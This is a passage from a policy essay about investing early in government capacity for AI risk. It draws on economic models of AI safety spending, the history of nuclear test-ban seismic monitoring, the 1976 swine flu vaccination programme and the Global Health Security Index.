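He turned this into a model that compares a little extra AI safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with the same work aimed at its arriving in 20 to 70 years. Nobody knows how hard either problem is, so he assumed the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of total effort. Each doubling of effort then adds the same amount to the chance of success, and one more researcher makes ten times as much difference to a problem that will receive a tenth as much work.

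In the first version of the model, the relative value of work aimed at the early scenario is the product of three ratios. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate them, and used the medians:

- The early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one.
- Work on the early scenario was 1.5 times as well aimed.
- The later problem would receive 10 times as much work in total.

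Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable. The second version assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1 per cent increase today leaves the total permanently 1 per cent higher. In that case, only the likelihood and the amount of past work matter. The later scenario had received about three times as much work, so work on the early scenario was 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, times as valuable. This makes work on the later scenario about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt chose the two versions to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

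Each ratio rests on five to eight very uncertain estimates. In the first version, multiplying the lowest values gives about 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt drew only modest conclusions, mainly that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude and that the early scenarios may deserve more attention than they were getting. The reasoning is more reliable than the numbers. If AI may arrive in 2030 or in 2050, a government has a reason to prepare for 2030 beyond what the probability alone suggests, because nobody can do that work later.

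### How fast to adopt and how much to spend

A government that cannot build capacity faster might instead slow the technology down. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) worked out how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth in every sector but may prove harmful. They call it a disaster if the technology does prove harmful, and in that case some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. They assume that the damage grows in proportion to the technology's power, and that society learns simply from time passing without a disaster.

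In one illustration, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster lies ahead, arriving after 20 years on average if it comes. Half the sectors that have adopted the technology then cannot abandon it, and the harm in each is between one and five times what the sector produces. Under the illustration's updating rule, 20 years without a disaster lower the chance that one lies ahead from 20 per cent to about 8. The best policy is to adopt slowly, starting with the sectors where harm would be smallest, and to speed up as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points.

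Acemoglu and Lensman find that a technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly, because it also does more damage if it goes wrong, and when the future gains are very large, a short delay takes away only a small part of them. They get this result for a planner who is indifferent to risk, so it comes from the irreversibility effect rather than risk aversion. Private companies bear only part of the harm, so they adopt too fast. A tax set separately for each sector could fully correct this. Where a government cannot set such taxes, a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can still improve on leaving companies alone, but it will not generally produce the best speed of adoption.

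The model is about adoption and includes no agency or inspectors, but it takes their work for granted. It assumes that society learns about the danger without effort and that the regulator knows roughly how much harm each sector could suffer. In practice, somebody has to find these things out. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that faster adoption can become the best policy if regulation can prevent misuse. A competent regulator may therefore be most valuable to people who want AI quickly, which is a better argument for bipartisan support than most that advocates offer. The figures of 40 and 60 years deserve little weight, since Acemoglu and Lensman themselves stress that their parameters are hugely uncertain. They also leave open what happens if early use speeds up learning, which might favour trying the technology in a few sectors first.

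In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks how much of national income should go towards making it safer. He starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual output per head of about $85,000. He points to Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

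In Jones's central case, humanity faces a single 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP on the problem every year for the decade, which would cut the risk to 0.67 per cent. He places no value on future generations here. Counting a future population the size of today's raises the recommended spending to 29.5 per cent of GDP a year.

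Jones also gives a simple condition for spending nothing: the product of three numbers must be below 1. The numbers are the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and what people would pay to remove the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the central case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. With an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, it is 0.3, and society should spend nothing.

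He then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges, such as an extinction risk between zero and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the runs and zero in about 33 per cent.

These numbers depend heavily on how effectively spending reduces the risk. Jones has no data on that, so he lets effectiveness range from zero to nearly perfect. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, calls the paper admirably bold and its analysis transparent, but points to huge uncertainty about the parameters. Jones accepts this, and told Gilson (2026) in an interview for Stanford's business school that he could not give the exact right number.

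Another problem with reading the 8.1 per cent as advice is that each run calculates the best spending for someone who already knows how large the risk is and how well the money works. A real government has to choose before it knows either. A small first outlay therefore has extra value if it reveals whether a larger one would do any good, and it is much easier to stop.

Jones's figures also cover all work that reduces the risk, and governance capacity is only one part of it. One per cent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, more than any programme of hiring, testing and secure communications could sensibly spend. His model supports the claim that the usual budgets are small relative to the stakes, but it does not show whether hiring 50 more evaluators would be worthwhile.

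### The objection from waste

That finance minister could accept everything so far and still refuse, partly because the agency would need more money after it was built. People who learned to test this year's models will know less about the models of five years from now, and good staff with no emergency to work on will leave. In the worked example, if the danger is certain to come, upkeep of 5 units a year lowers the break-even point only slightly, from 84 to about 80 per cent. If the danger has only a 5 per cent chance of being real, the total cost of building and upkeep exceeds the expected benefit within three years of the agency's opening.

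Salaries also leave out the value of the work that staff would otherwise have done. AI safety specialists are scarce, and those a government hires might otherwise have done research that made the systems safer. A state that recruited 30 experienced evaluators would be hiring as many people as METR employs. The supply of such people cannot grow within a year as a budget can, so an "extraordinary" budget may mostly raise their pay.

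The minister can also quote Ord on the advantage of working later. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, makes a similar point about technical research. As superhuman AI gets closer, researchers can be more confident that they are experimenting on the kind of system that will matter. An agency that hires early may choose experts in the wrong subject, who will then influence later hiring.

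Finally, huge stakes can justify any amount of spending. If the loss is the whole future of humanity, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it outweighs every school and hospital in the budget. The same reasoning works for any imaginable catastrophe, so it gives a government no way to choose between catastrophes or decide when it has spent enough. Winter and Bullock come close to this reasoning when they say that governments should be "not at all concerned" with the financial cost of a realistic and probably helpful measure.

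I find the reply to the first complaint the most convincing, though only for some kinds of capacity.

People who test each new model as it appears keep their skills up to date by doing the work. Britain's AI Security Institute works this way, and its staff find faults in current systems while they prepare for more dangerous ones. The objection that skills go stale still holds for capacity that sits unused, such as a reserve corps that never holds an exercise. Ord's argument for early training covers only lasting improvements that need little upkeep.

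The shortage of people is a harder objection to answer. Government jobs can train newcomers and so enlarge the pool, which is Ord's argument for early growth. But this takes years, and he warns that a field that grows too quickly may lose its core values or collapse. In the short run, a government competes with safety research for the same people, so it should probably spend more of its early money on training than on outbidding other employers.

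Whether early preparation addresses the right problems depends largely on what the government builds. It can leave detailed rules and specialised tests until it knows more, while still hiring people who are able to write them. Without those people, it could not use what it learns to direct the later work better.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, concede most of the complaint about huge stakes. They say that a prominent argument for preventing catastrophes, which appeals to the value of the far future, implies that people alive today should bear extreme costs, and that a democratic government cannot base its policy on this. They argue that governments do not need that argument, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on reducing catastrophic risk. Jones's calculation is an example. It counts only the lives of people alive today and,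 unlike an argument from infinite stakes, it can come out against spending, as it did in a third of his runs.

### The measured return on disaster preparedness

No one has measured the return on preparing for an AI catastrophe, but researchers have measured it for floods, storms and earthquakes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending, disaster damage and the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 across 3,141 American counties. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, training for firefighters and planning for hurricanes.

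"Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy" (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) estimated that a dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but on average did not respond to preparedness spending, which gave presidents little reason to fund it.

Healy and Malhotra suggest several explanations. Relief spending mostly goes directly to individuals, while preparedness spending pays for public goods. Rescues are more likely to appear on television than drainage works. The benefits of preparedness may come after the president who funded it has left office, and voters may care little about distant benefits. Voters also cannot see how bad the flood would have been without the new defences.

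WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports that only 3 per cent of federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010 went to preparedness. The researchers behind that figure attribute opposition to preparedness to poor information about its advantages, not to a lack of experience with disasters. Whether voters are short-sighted about preparedness is disputed. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that they value it more than legislators think, and puts the return at $4 to $15 for each dollar spent on preparedness.

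The 15-to-1 return is not a sound estimate for AI, because floods recur, engineers know what a levee does, and the figure is an average over many counties and years. There is no such record for preparing for an unprecedented danger, and the return could be far higher or zero.

The political lesson applies better to AI, because the benefits of preparing for it are even harder to see. Cotton-Barratt points out that if people sensibly prepare for early AI because they give it a 1 per cent chance, their work will look foolish in most of the 99 per cent of cases where it doesn't arrive early. The American swine flu programme of 1976, which prepared for an epidemic that never came, has been seen as foolish ever since. Officials who expect to be judged the same way will tend to prepare too little.

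It would be fairer to judge those who prepare by what they knew at the time, but that standard can also protect bad programmes. When no disaster happens, an agency that prevented one and an agency that never could have may leave the same record. Exercises can help tell them apart. A government can hide a dangerous ability in a model and see whether its evaluators find it, or rehearse a shutdown and time it.

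## Nuclear test-ban monitoring, built before there was a treaty

Seismologists preparing to monitor a nuclear test ban held three international exercises of this kind between 1984 and 2000. North Korea's nuclear tests, which began in 2006, showed how well the resulting network worked.

Participants wrote much of the history. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* is by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who all made their careers at NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute. *The GSE Story* is by Console (2025), who was an Italian delegate. Both are good sources for dates and designs, but all four writers have a stake in the conclusion that the work mattered.

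### Experts with a mandate but no treaty

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and instruments thousands of kilometres away can record the waves. Telling a small explosion from an earthquake or a mining blast is harder. In 1958 experts from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva and outlined a worldwide network of about 170 monitoring stations, which nobody built. Five years later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Ringdal and colleagues explain that underground tests stayed legal because scientists could not yet verify a ban on them. Console notes that the 1958 network would probably have monitored the world down to magnitude 3 rather than magnitude 4, a tenfold difference in ground motion.

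Experts continued to meet occasionally, but after a session in 1973 two Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that such meetings would never produce a working system. They wanted a standing group with a political mandate, and in July 1976 the United Nations' disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE). The group was to specify a network of seismic stations, the means of sending their data, and the centres that would process it. Within four sessions, scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union, both German states, India and Pakistan had taken part.

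*Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) credits the group with keeping the idea of a ban alive when there was "little or no political appetite" for one. This slightly overstates the group's role, since Washington, London and Moscow were negotiating a ban when it first met. But those talks ended in 1979 without a treaty, and the conference didn't give anyone a mandate to write one for another fourteen years.

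Under the group's first design, from 1978, more than fifty existing observatories would send a short summary of each signal, with its arrival time, frequency and strength, by telex over the world's weather-reporting network. They would send the full recording, which was far larger, only on request. International centres would combine the summaries to work out where each event had happened. Ringdal and colleagues say the current system is still based on this design, though almost all the technology has changed.

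### What the three trials found

The group tested its designs in three trials, each called a GSE Technical Test, or GSETT. The details below come from Ringdal and colleagues.

| Trial | Participation | Data centres | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1, October to December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia | Exchange of short summaries | Equipment and standards needed more work |
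| GSETT-2, April to June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | The same three and Canberra | Exchange of full recordings | The final system should have a single centre |
| GSETT-3, 1995 to 2000 | 133 stations and 60 countries by the end | Arlington | The whole system, running continuously | The treaty organisation took over the software |

The pace of the work depended largely on politics. Until the mid-1980s the Soviet Union and its allies wanted to move in small steps, and Soviet experts stayed away from technical workshops outside Geneva. In July 1986, with Mikhail Gorbachev in power, the Soviet ambassador proposed that countries exchange full recordings. That allowed the group to redesign the system around digital data in a 1989 report.

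The second trial also showed that the software for combining data from many stations was not good enough. The usual method started with a guess at where an event had happened and searched for signals that fitted. In 1989 NORSAR had developed an alternative, which covers the globe with a grid and continuously checks, for each point, whether stations have recorded signals at the times expected from an event there. When enough signals match, the software declares an event. The prototype centre in Arlington adopted this method for the third trial. The United States paid for the centre, which employed about 50 people and cost an estimated $30 million a year. Its reviewed bulletins eventually listed more than 99,000 events.

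Meanwhile the instruments improved. In 1976 the American defence research agency ARPA cut back a huge array of seismometers it had funded in Norway, and NORSAR used some of the spare sensors for an experiment. Six sensors spread over two kilometres located regional events automatically, typically within about 30 kilometres of the position given by the whole Nordic network. A full version with 25 sensors opened in 1985 and became the model for small arrays in other countries. In December 1988 the two Norwegian arrays automatically detected a Soviet test of only 0.2 kilotons (200 tons of TNT equivalent) in Kazakhstan, about 4,000 kilometres away.

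In 1979, Soviet engineers set off a third-of-a-kiloton explosion beside a Ukrainian coal mine, apparently to clear it of methane. The large Norwegian array detected it, but the analyst judged the signal too poor to publish, and NORSAR kept the raw data for only a year. Nobody yet had the regional network that would have marked the signal as suspicious. The outside world learned of the explosion in 1992 from the newspaper *Izvestia*.

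Experts also had to learn to avoid false accusations. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and for years some Americans suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. They were judging Soviet explosions partly by experience in Nevada, where young, active rock absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The old, stable rock under Kazakhstan transmits it more efficiently, so the same explosion looks larger from abroad. NORSAR's scientists used a different type of wave to correct for this, and in 1988 each superpower measured an explosion at the other's test site. The results were consistent with the limit, and the controversy died down.

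### What the negotiators inherited

The disarmament conference agreed in August 1993 to negotiate a comprehensive ban, and talks began in 1994. The group presented its plan for the third trial to the negotiators that March. By then it could offer them:

- a network design with two kinds of station, primary ones that send data all the time and auxiliary ones that send it on request
- a plan for one international data centre, along with a processing method that NORSAR had run since 1989
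- many high-quality stations already operating in quiet places
- a body of experts from rival countries who had worked together for years.

The monitoring system was not yet complete when the test-ban talks began. The third trial started regular operation only in January 1995, a year into the talks, and the software was still under construction.

Much of this went into the treaty. Its 50 primary seismic stations came largely from those in the third trial. The group proposed 128 auxiliary stations and the negotiators settled on 120. They also adopted the concept of the data centre, which collects and analyses the data, but left each member state to decide for itself whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

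Politics still influenced the choice of stations, despite the technical preparation. China wanted an extra underwater listening station north of Norway, which Russia would not accept, and the Norwegian delegates resolved the dispute by offering a seismic station on the island of Jan Mayen. Russia then complained that the network would monitor its Arctic test site more closely than the American site in Nevada. The nuclear powers settled that complaint by rearranging a few stations and including a new array about 250 kilometres from the Nevada site.

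The other monitoring methods provide the best evidence of how much the early start mattered. The treaty also relies on hydroacoustic stations, which detect sound in the oceans; infrasound stations, which detect very low-frequency sound in the air; and radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Countries had shared little knowledge of these methods and had never tested them together. Negotiators formed an expert group on the whole monitoring system only in late 1994, and about a year later it had essentially agreed on all the networks.

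This counts against the idea that every tool needs eighteen years of preparation. But many of the experts who worked so fast came from the GSE, and they modelled the new networks on the seismic one. Negotiators left out methods that lacked both shared experience and an advocate. They dropped a dedicated satellite system because of its price, and nobody pushed hard enough for optical sensors.

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3 on 10 September 1996, three years after the mandate of August 1993. A group founded in 1993 would have had only those three years to do what the GSE had spent most of two decades on. But it would have started with better computers and a cooperative Russia, so the true lead time was probably much shorter than eighteen years. Even so, planning a global trial, running it and correcting its faults would have taken most of the three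 years.

### The network since 1996

A preparatory organisation in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO after the full name of the treaty body, has been building the network since 1997. The plan is for 321 stations and 16 laboratories:

| Method | Stations planned |
|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 |
| Radionuclide | 80 |
| Infrasound | 60 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 |

The organisation certified the first station, the large Norwegian array, in 2000 and its 300th facility in 2019. According to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*, the few that remain pose the hardest logistical and political problems. India, for example, refused to let the treaty name any stations on its territory. By the end of June 2025, the organisation had installed 301 of the 321 stations and certified 292 of them (CTBTO, 2025).

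The organisation spent about $3.15 billion from 1997 to 2025, or roughly $108 million a year, with around 80 per cent going to verification. CTBTO's *The Organization* gives a budget of $139 million for 2026 and a staff of more than 300.

North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Ringdal and colleagues report that the yields increased over time, so the first test was the hardest to detect. It also came when the network was still incomplete, six years after the first station had qualified. The network detected it, and the organisation quickly reported it to the states that had signed the treaty. CTBTO (2026) reports that the network detected all of North Korea's declared tests, and Floyd (2026), in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, adds that this includes the smallest. Floyd, who heads the organisation, says the network can detect an explosion of 500 tons,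 about 3 per cent of the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

That record covers only tests that a government announced, so it cannot show how many secret ones the network might miss. The treaty also bans nuclear explosions of any size, including those well below 500 tons. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that the US State Department has voiced concern about Russian and Chinese activities since 2019, and that President Trump accused both countries of testing at the end of 2025. Both countries deny it. If the alleged tests were very small, the stations alone may not be able to settle whether they took place.

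### How far the case supports early building

On-site inspectors might settle the question, but none can be sent until the treaty is in force. The executive council could then, by 30 votes out of 51, send a team to search up to 1,000 square kilometres and, as a last resort, drill for radioactive samples. The organisation still practises inspections, and Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* describes plans for a full-scale rehearsal.

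Thirty years after its adoption, the treaty still lacks ratifications from nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it before it can enter into force. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Another 170 or so countries have ratified, but the treaty cannot enter into force without the remaining nine. European Leadership Network's *Tried and tested* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China.

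Late in the talks, negotiators improvised the clause that now blocks the treaty. Many delegations had expected a simple rule like the Chemical Weapons Convention's, which required any 65 ratifications. Then they saw that convention approaching 65 without the two main owners of chemical weapons. They decided that every nuclear power had to join the test ban, and to avoid naming the suspected ones, they listed the 44 members of the conference that had nuclear reactors, which gave each a veto. Under the simpler rule, the treaty would have come into force long ago, though without the United States or China. The GSE had practised the seismology for two decades, but its mandate did not cover the law. Advocates of early preparation for AI could conclude that legal triggers and voting rules need as much practice as technical tools.

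The network has nevertheless been useful without the treaty. Lassina Zerbo, a former head of the organisation, told EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb* that it was operating the network basically as if the treaty were in force. Norway's parliament instructed its government to behave the same way. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a government with only some parts of a capacity may effectively have no capacity, but the network is a partial exception. Member states receive its data, and the organisation can tell the world about a test without legal authority, though it cannot investigate when it is unclear whether a test took place. The stations also provided important data on the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and the 2011 Fukushima accident, so part of the spending was a low-regret measure.

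It is harder to say whether monitoring has reduced testing. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and fewer than a dozen since. However, the Soviet Union stopped in 1990 and the United States and Britain in 1992, before the network existed. The end of the Cold War explains those decisions better than seismic monitoring does. Reliable monitoring probably makes it easier for governments to keep to a moratorium, because each can see that the others are not openly testing, but it did not stop North Korea from testing.

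Test-ban monitoring also depended less on the prospect of a treaty than its admirers suggest. A capacity built for a future need is easier to fund if it is also useful now, and this one was. The United States had spent about $450 million on seismic detection research by 1970, and it paid for the Norwegian array because it wanted to know about Soviet tests whether or not there was a treaty. The GSE could build on that work. In the mid-1990s, when the treaty was close but American funding for NORSAR looked likely to shrink, the institute kept going partly through a Norwegian programme on nuclear safety in the far north.

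The group avoided lock-in until 1996, replacing its telex-based design and abandoning multiple data centres after trying them. The design became hard to change once negotiators wrote it into the treaty. The treaty lists stations by location, and Ringdal and colleagues note that the monitoring technologies can be changed only after the treaty enters into force. The network therefore still relies on the four methods chosen in the 1990s, although satellite imagery has since become much easier to obtain. States can use satellite images in their own assessments, but the organisation cannot add satellites to its network.

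### What carries over to AI

The GSE shows that scientists from rival states can work out how to measure something before their governments agree to limit it. The group started with little, and for ten years the Soviet side shared only summaries. The United States and China could begin just as modestly on AI, for instance by comparing methods for testing dangerous capabilities. They could also divide the work as the treaty does, with an international centre supplying the data and governments drawing the conclusions. Ringdal and colleagues warn that this works only for governments with their own experts, which many developing countries lack. Most of the twenty jurisdictions in the survey by Schwab and colleagues would face the same problem with AI.

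The comparison with AI is much weaker for measurement. Seismic waves travel through Kazakh rock today just as they did in 1976, so once scientists had corrected for the geology, the correction stayed valid. People who test AI models must recheck with each new model whether their tests still measure what they did before. Seismologists could also check their methods against hundreds of real underground explosions, while nobody has a comparable record of AI systems that escaped control or of states that broke an AI agreement.

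The waves from a nuclear explosion also cross borders, so a Norwegian station can record them without Moscow's permission. Training a dangerous model produces no such signal, although some proposals for AI verification track chips or electricity because these are physical and can be counted. An inspector generally needs access to a model to find out what it can do, so AI verification would depend from the start on the kind of cooperation that the test ban reserves for on-site inspections, a part of the system that has never operated.

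Governments may also not have two decades for a sequence of trials. The quick work on the three newer monitoring methods is a better model than the long history of seismic monitoring, but it was quick because the GSE had already trained the people and shown them what a network should look like.

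## Pandemic preparedness: swine flu in 1976 and Covid-19

In March 1976, American health officials had about two weeks to decide whether to order a vaccine against a flu pandemic that might never come. Joseph Califano, who became health secretary the following year, asked two Harvard professors to draw lessons from what followed. Their study, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), reconstructed the decision from official files, press reports and interviews with the people who made it.

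### From Fort Dix to the White House

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread through Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey. One recruit refused to go into hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in samples from four men, including the recruit who died. Most of the sick recruits had an ordinary strain, but further tests raised the number of swine flu cases to thirteen and suggested that the virus had infected up to 500 men.

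Experts had several reasons to worry. The men seemed to have caught the virus from one another, not from pigs. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. Leading specialists assumed, from only a few examples, that so large a change in the virus's surface proteins always led to a pandemic. They also believed that a virus of the same type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 20 million people, half a million of them American. But by early March investigators had found no human-to-human spread anywhere else.

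The CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met on 10 March. Manufacturers had just finished the next season's ordinary flu vaccine, which they grew in fertilised hens' eggs. David Sencer, who directed the CDC in 1976, and Donald Millar, who managed the vaccination programme there, explain in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that the industry normally slaughtered its roosters at that point and could not then resume production for several months.

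The committee agreed that manufacturing had to start. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but nobody discussed the figures. Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, asked at what point officials would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. According to a *New York Times* reporter in the room, nobody answered him.

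Officials conveyed less of the committee's doubt as they passed its advice up through the government. Three days later Sencer described widespread swine flu as a "strong possibility" in a memorandum and recommended vaccinating the whole population. Two days after that, the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that experts projected a million American deaths in 1976. On 24 March President Gerald Ford asked a room of scientists whether anyone objected to the plan. Nobody spoke, but Alexander had not been invited. Ford then told the press, alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the two polio vaccines, that the government would buy enough vaccine for every American. By mid-April Congress had approved the $135 million he requested.

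Field trials showed that a single dose either failed to protect children or gave many of them sore arms and fevers. In June the insurance industry refused to cover the manufacturers, who then refused to bottle the vaccine. Sencer and Millar say that in January, before the swine flu outbreak, the CDC had proposed a law to compensate people injured by vaccines, and that an official in the Surgeon General's office sent the proposal back with the note "This is not a problem." Congress passed a liability law in August. Neustadt and Fineberg doubt that it would have done so without the alarm over a deadly outbreak among American Legion members in Philadelphia, which turned out not to be flu.

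Vaccination began on 1 October, and in eleven weeks more than 40 million civilians were vaccinated, twice the previous record for a flu season. In late November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal, and more reports followed. Early data suggested that the risk of the syndrome was eleven times higher than normal, at about one case in 105,000 vaccinated people, and that the risk of death was one in 2 million. Among 40 million people, those rates imply roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. A later review, *Vaccine Hesitancy*, gives a similar figure for 1976 of one extra case per 100,000, but notes that subsequent research on the link has been inconsistent.

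The government suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed mass vaccination. The pandemic did not come.

### One decision instead of several

Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticism is that Sencer presented vaccine manufacture and mass vaccination as a single decision. Manufacturers needed an answer about eggs within two weeks, but vaccination could not begin until the summer at the earliest. Combining the decisions left the White House two weeks to examine both.

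The combined decision also gave officials no occasion to change their minds. By June there was still no sign of swine flu anywhere, and Sabin now argued for storing the vaccine and training volunteers who could vaccinate a neighbourhood in a day or two. Ford had no grounds to reconsider, because nobody had told him in March what evidence should change the plan, and his advisers still told him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown.

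A plan that kept the decisions apart, assembled from Neustadt and Fineberg's suggestions and Alexander's, would have had four steps:

1. In March, order the eggs and start making vaccine.
2. Over the spring and summer, test one and two doses on children, settle who pays for injuries, train vaccinators and watch for new cases.
3. Agree on a trigger for vaccination, such as a second confirmed outbreak of a given size. An automatic trigger would have met any fear that the budget office or an election campaign might block a later decision.
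4. Fix a date for review. Alexander wrote to Sencer that there was still time for caution if no significant outbreak had appeared by September.

Britain chose something closer to this in 1976. It set up a programme for people at high risk and kept a small stockpile, while researchers tested the new virus on volunteers to see how severe it was.

CDC staff had a serious objection to stockpiling the vaccine and waiting to use it. A vaccine takes two weeks to produce immunity and a national campaign would last two or three months, but air travel could spread a pandemic strain across the country in less than two months. In the terms used for AI, the warning time would have been shorter than the lead time, even with the vaccine already made.

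The programme's actual pace gives this objection some support. It vaccinated 6.4 million people in its best week, and at that rate the 146 million doses on order would have taken about 23 weeks to give. But few Americans felt any urgency that autumn, and one state health commissioner claimed that in a real emergency he could have vaccinated his state in six weeks. Neustadt and Fineberg also found that the CDC's study of the question had assumed clinics would close on Sundays and had not considered training emergency staff in advance, as the Army trains reservists. Nobody ran a rehearsal in a few counties to test either side's estimate.

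A rough calculation shows when waiting would have been the worse choice. At the death rate later estimated for the vaccine, giving it to 200 million people would kill about 100. A government that waits avoids those deaths if no pandemic comes. If one does come, it has to vaccinate everyone anyway, so the vaccine kills just as many people, and others die because they were vaccinated too late. Vaccinating everyone at once therefore leads to fewer expected deaths if *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × 100, where *p* is the chance of a pandemic and *L* is the number of lives lost through the delay.

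| Chance of a pandemic | Lives that waiting must cost before vaccinating at once is better |
|---|---|
| 20% | 400 |
| 2% | 4,900 |
| 0.1% | about 100,000 |

On these numbers, Sencer's position in March was stronger than its reputation. Even a 2 per cent chance of a severe pandemic could justify vaccinating at once, since one might easily kill 5,000 people during a delay. But the case weakened with every month without an outbreak. If the chance had fallen to about 0.1 per cent by October, only a pandemic nearly as deadly as that of 1918 would have justified starting vaccination. The calculation also leaves out money, public trust and nearly 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, and it uses a vaccine risk that nobody knew until people had been vaccinated.

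Sencer and Millar still defend the programme, arguing that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. They say its cost of $137 million, less than $500 million in 2005 dollars, was trivial compared with the cost of a pandemic. They were defending their own record, since both had run the programme and Califano removed Sencer as CDC director in February 1977. But they concede that the decision to start vaccination because of the Fort Dix outbreak alone is open to serious question, and that making the programme a presidential initiative made it harder to stop.

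The money was not the main loss, and some of it bought lasting improvements. The CDC gained a far better system for tracking disease and side effects, and Congress had to face the problem of liability. The greater damage was to the CDC's reputation. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that journalists had regarded the CDC as almost the last federal agency above suspicion, and that it had lost its innocence. In the interview *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), Fineberg was still explaining the episode's relevance to officials facing a new strain of swine flu.

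Nearly all of this harm came from using the capacity, because the vaccine could paralyse people only if it was given to them. That supports the distinction between building a capacity and using it, but the episode also shows how easily building can lead to use. By June several state officials opposed a change of plan because their preparations had too much momentum to interrupt. An AI institute that finds an alarming ability in a model could face similar pressure, and it would be better prepared if it had already written down which results would justify asking for a halt and which would call only for more tests.

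### The country that ranked first

In October 2019, a few weeks before the first known cases of Covid-19, the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by their readiness for epidemics. It had taken more than two years to prepare, according to Goldschmidt (2022) in *The Global Health Security Index*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, two American organisations, produced it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. They used published information to answer 140 questions about each country, covering prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international rules and wider risks.

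The United States ranked first, with 83.5 points out of 100 against an average of about 40, and Britain ranked second. Both countries then had some of the highest Covid-19 death tolls in the rich world, and by 2022 the official American count had passed one million.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores on the index with their reported Covid-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The correlation was weak, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was also in the wrong direction, since countries with higher scores tended to report slightly more deaths. Scores from the Joint External Evaluation, a separate review in which outside experts assess a country's health defences, also correlated positively with deaths, at 0.37.

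Reported deaths are a poor way to compare countries, however. Suppose two countries each lose 1,000 people per million to Covid-19, but one identifies 90 per cent of these deaths as Covid-19 and the other only 30 per cent. The first will appear to have done three times as badly because it has better laboratories and records, which also raise its score on the index. Countries with high scores also tend to have older populations, and Covid-19 was much more dangerous to old people.

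Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, conclude that the apparent harm from preparedness is largely an artefact of misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows the effect of the corrections one at a time. It compares countries 300 days after their first case, holding their income before the pandemic constant:

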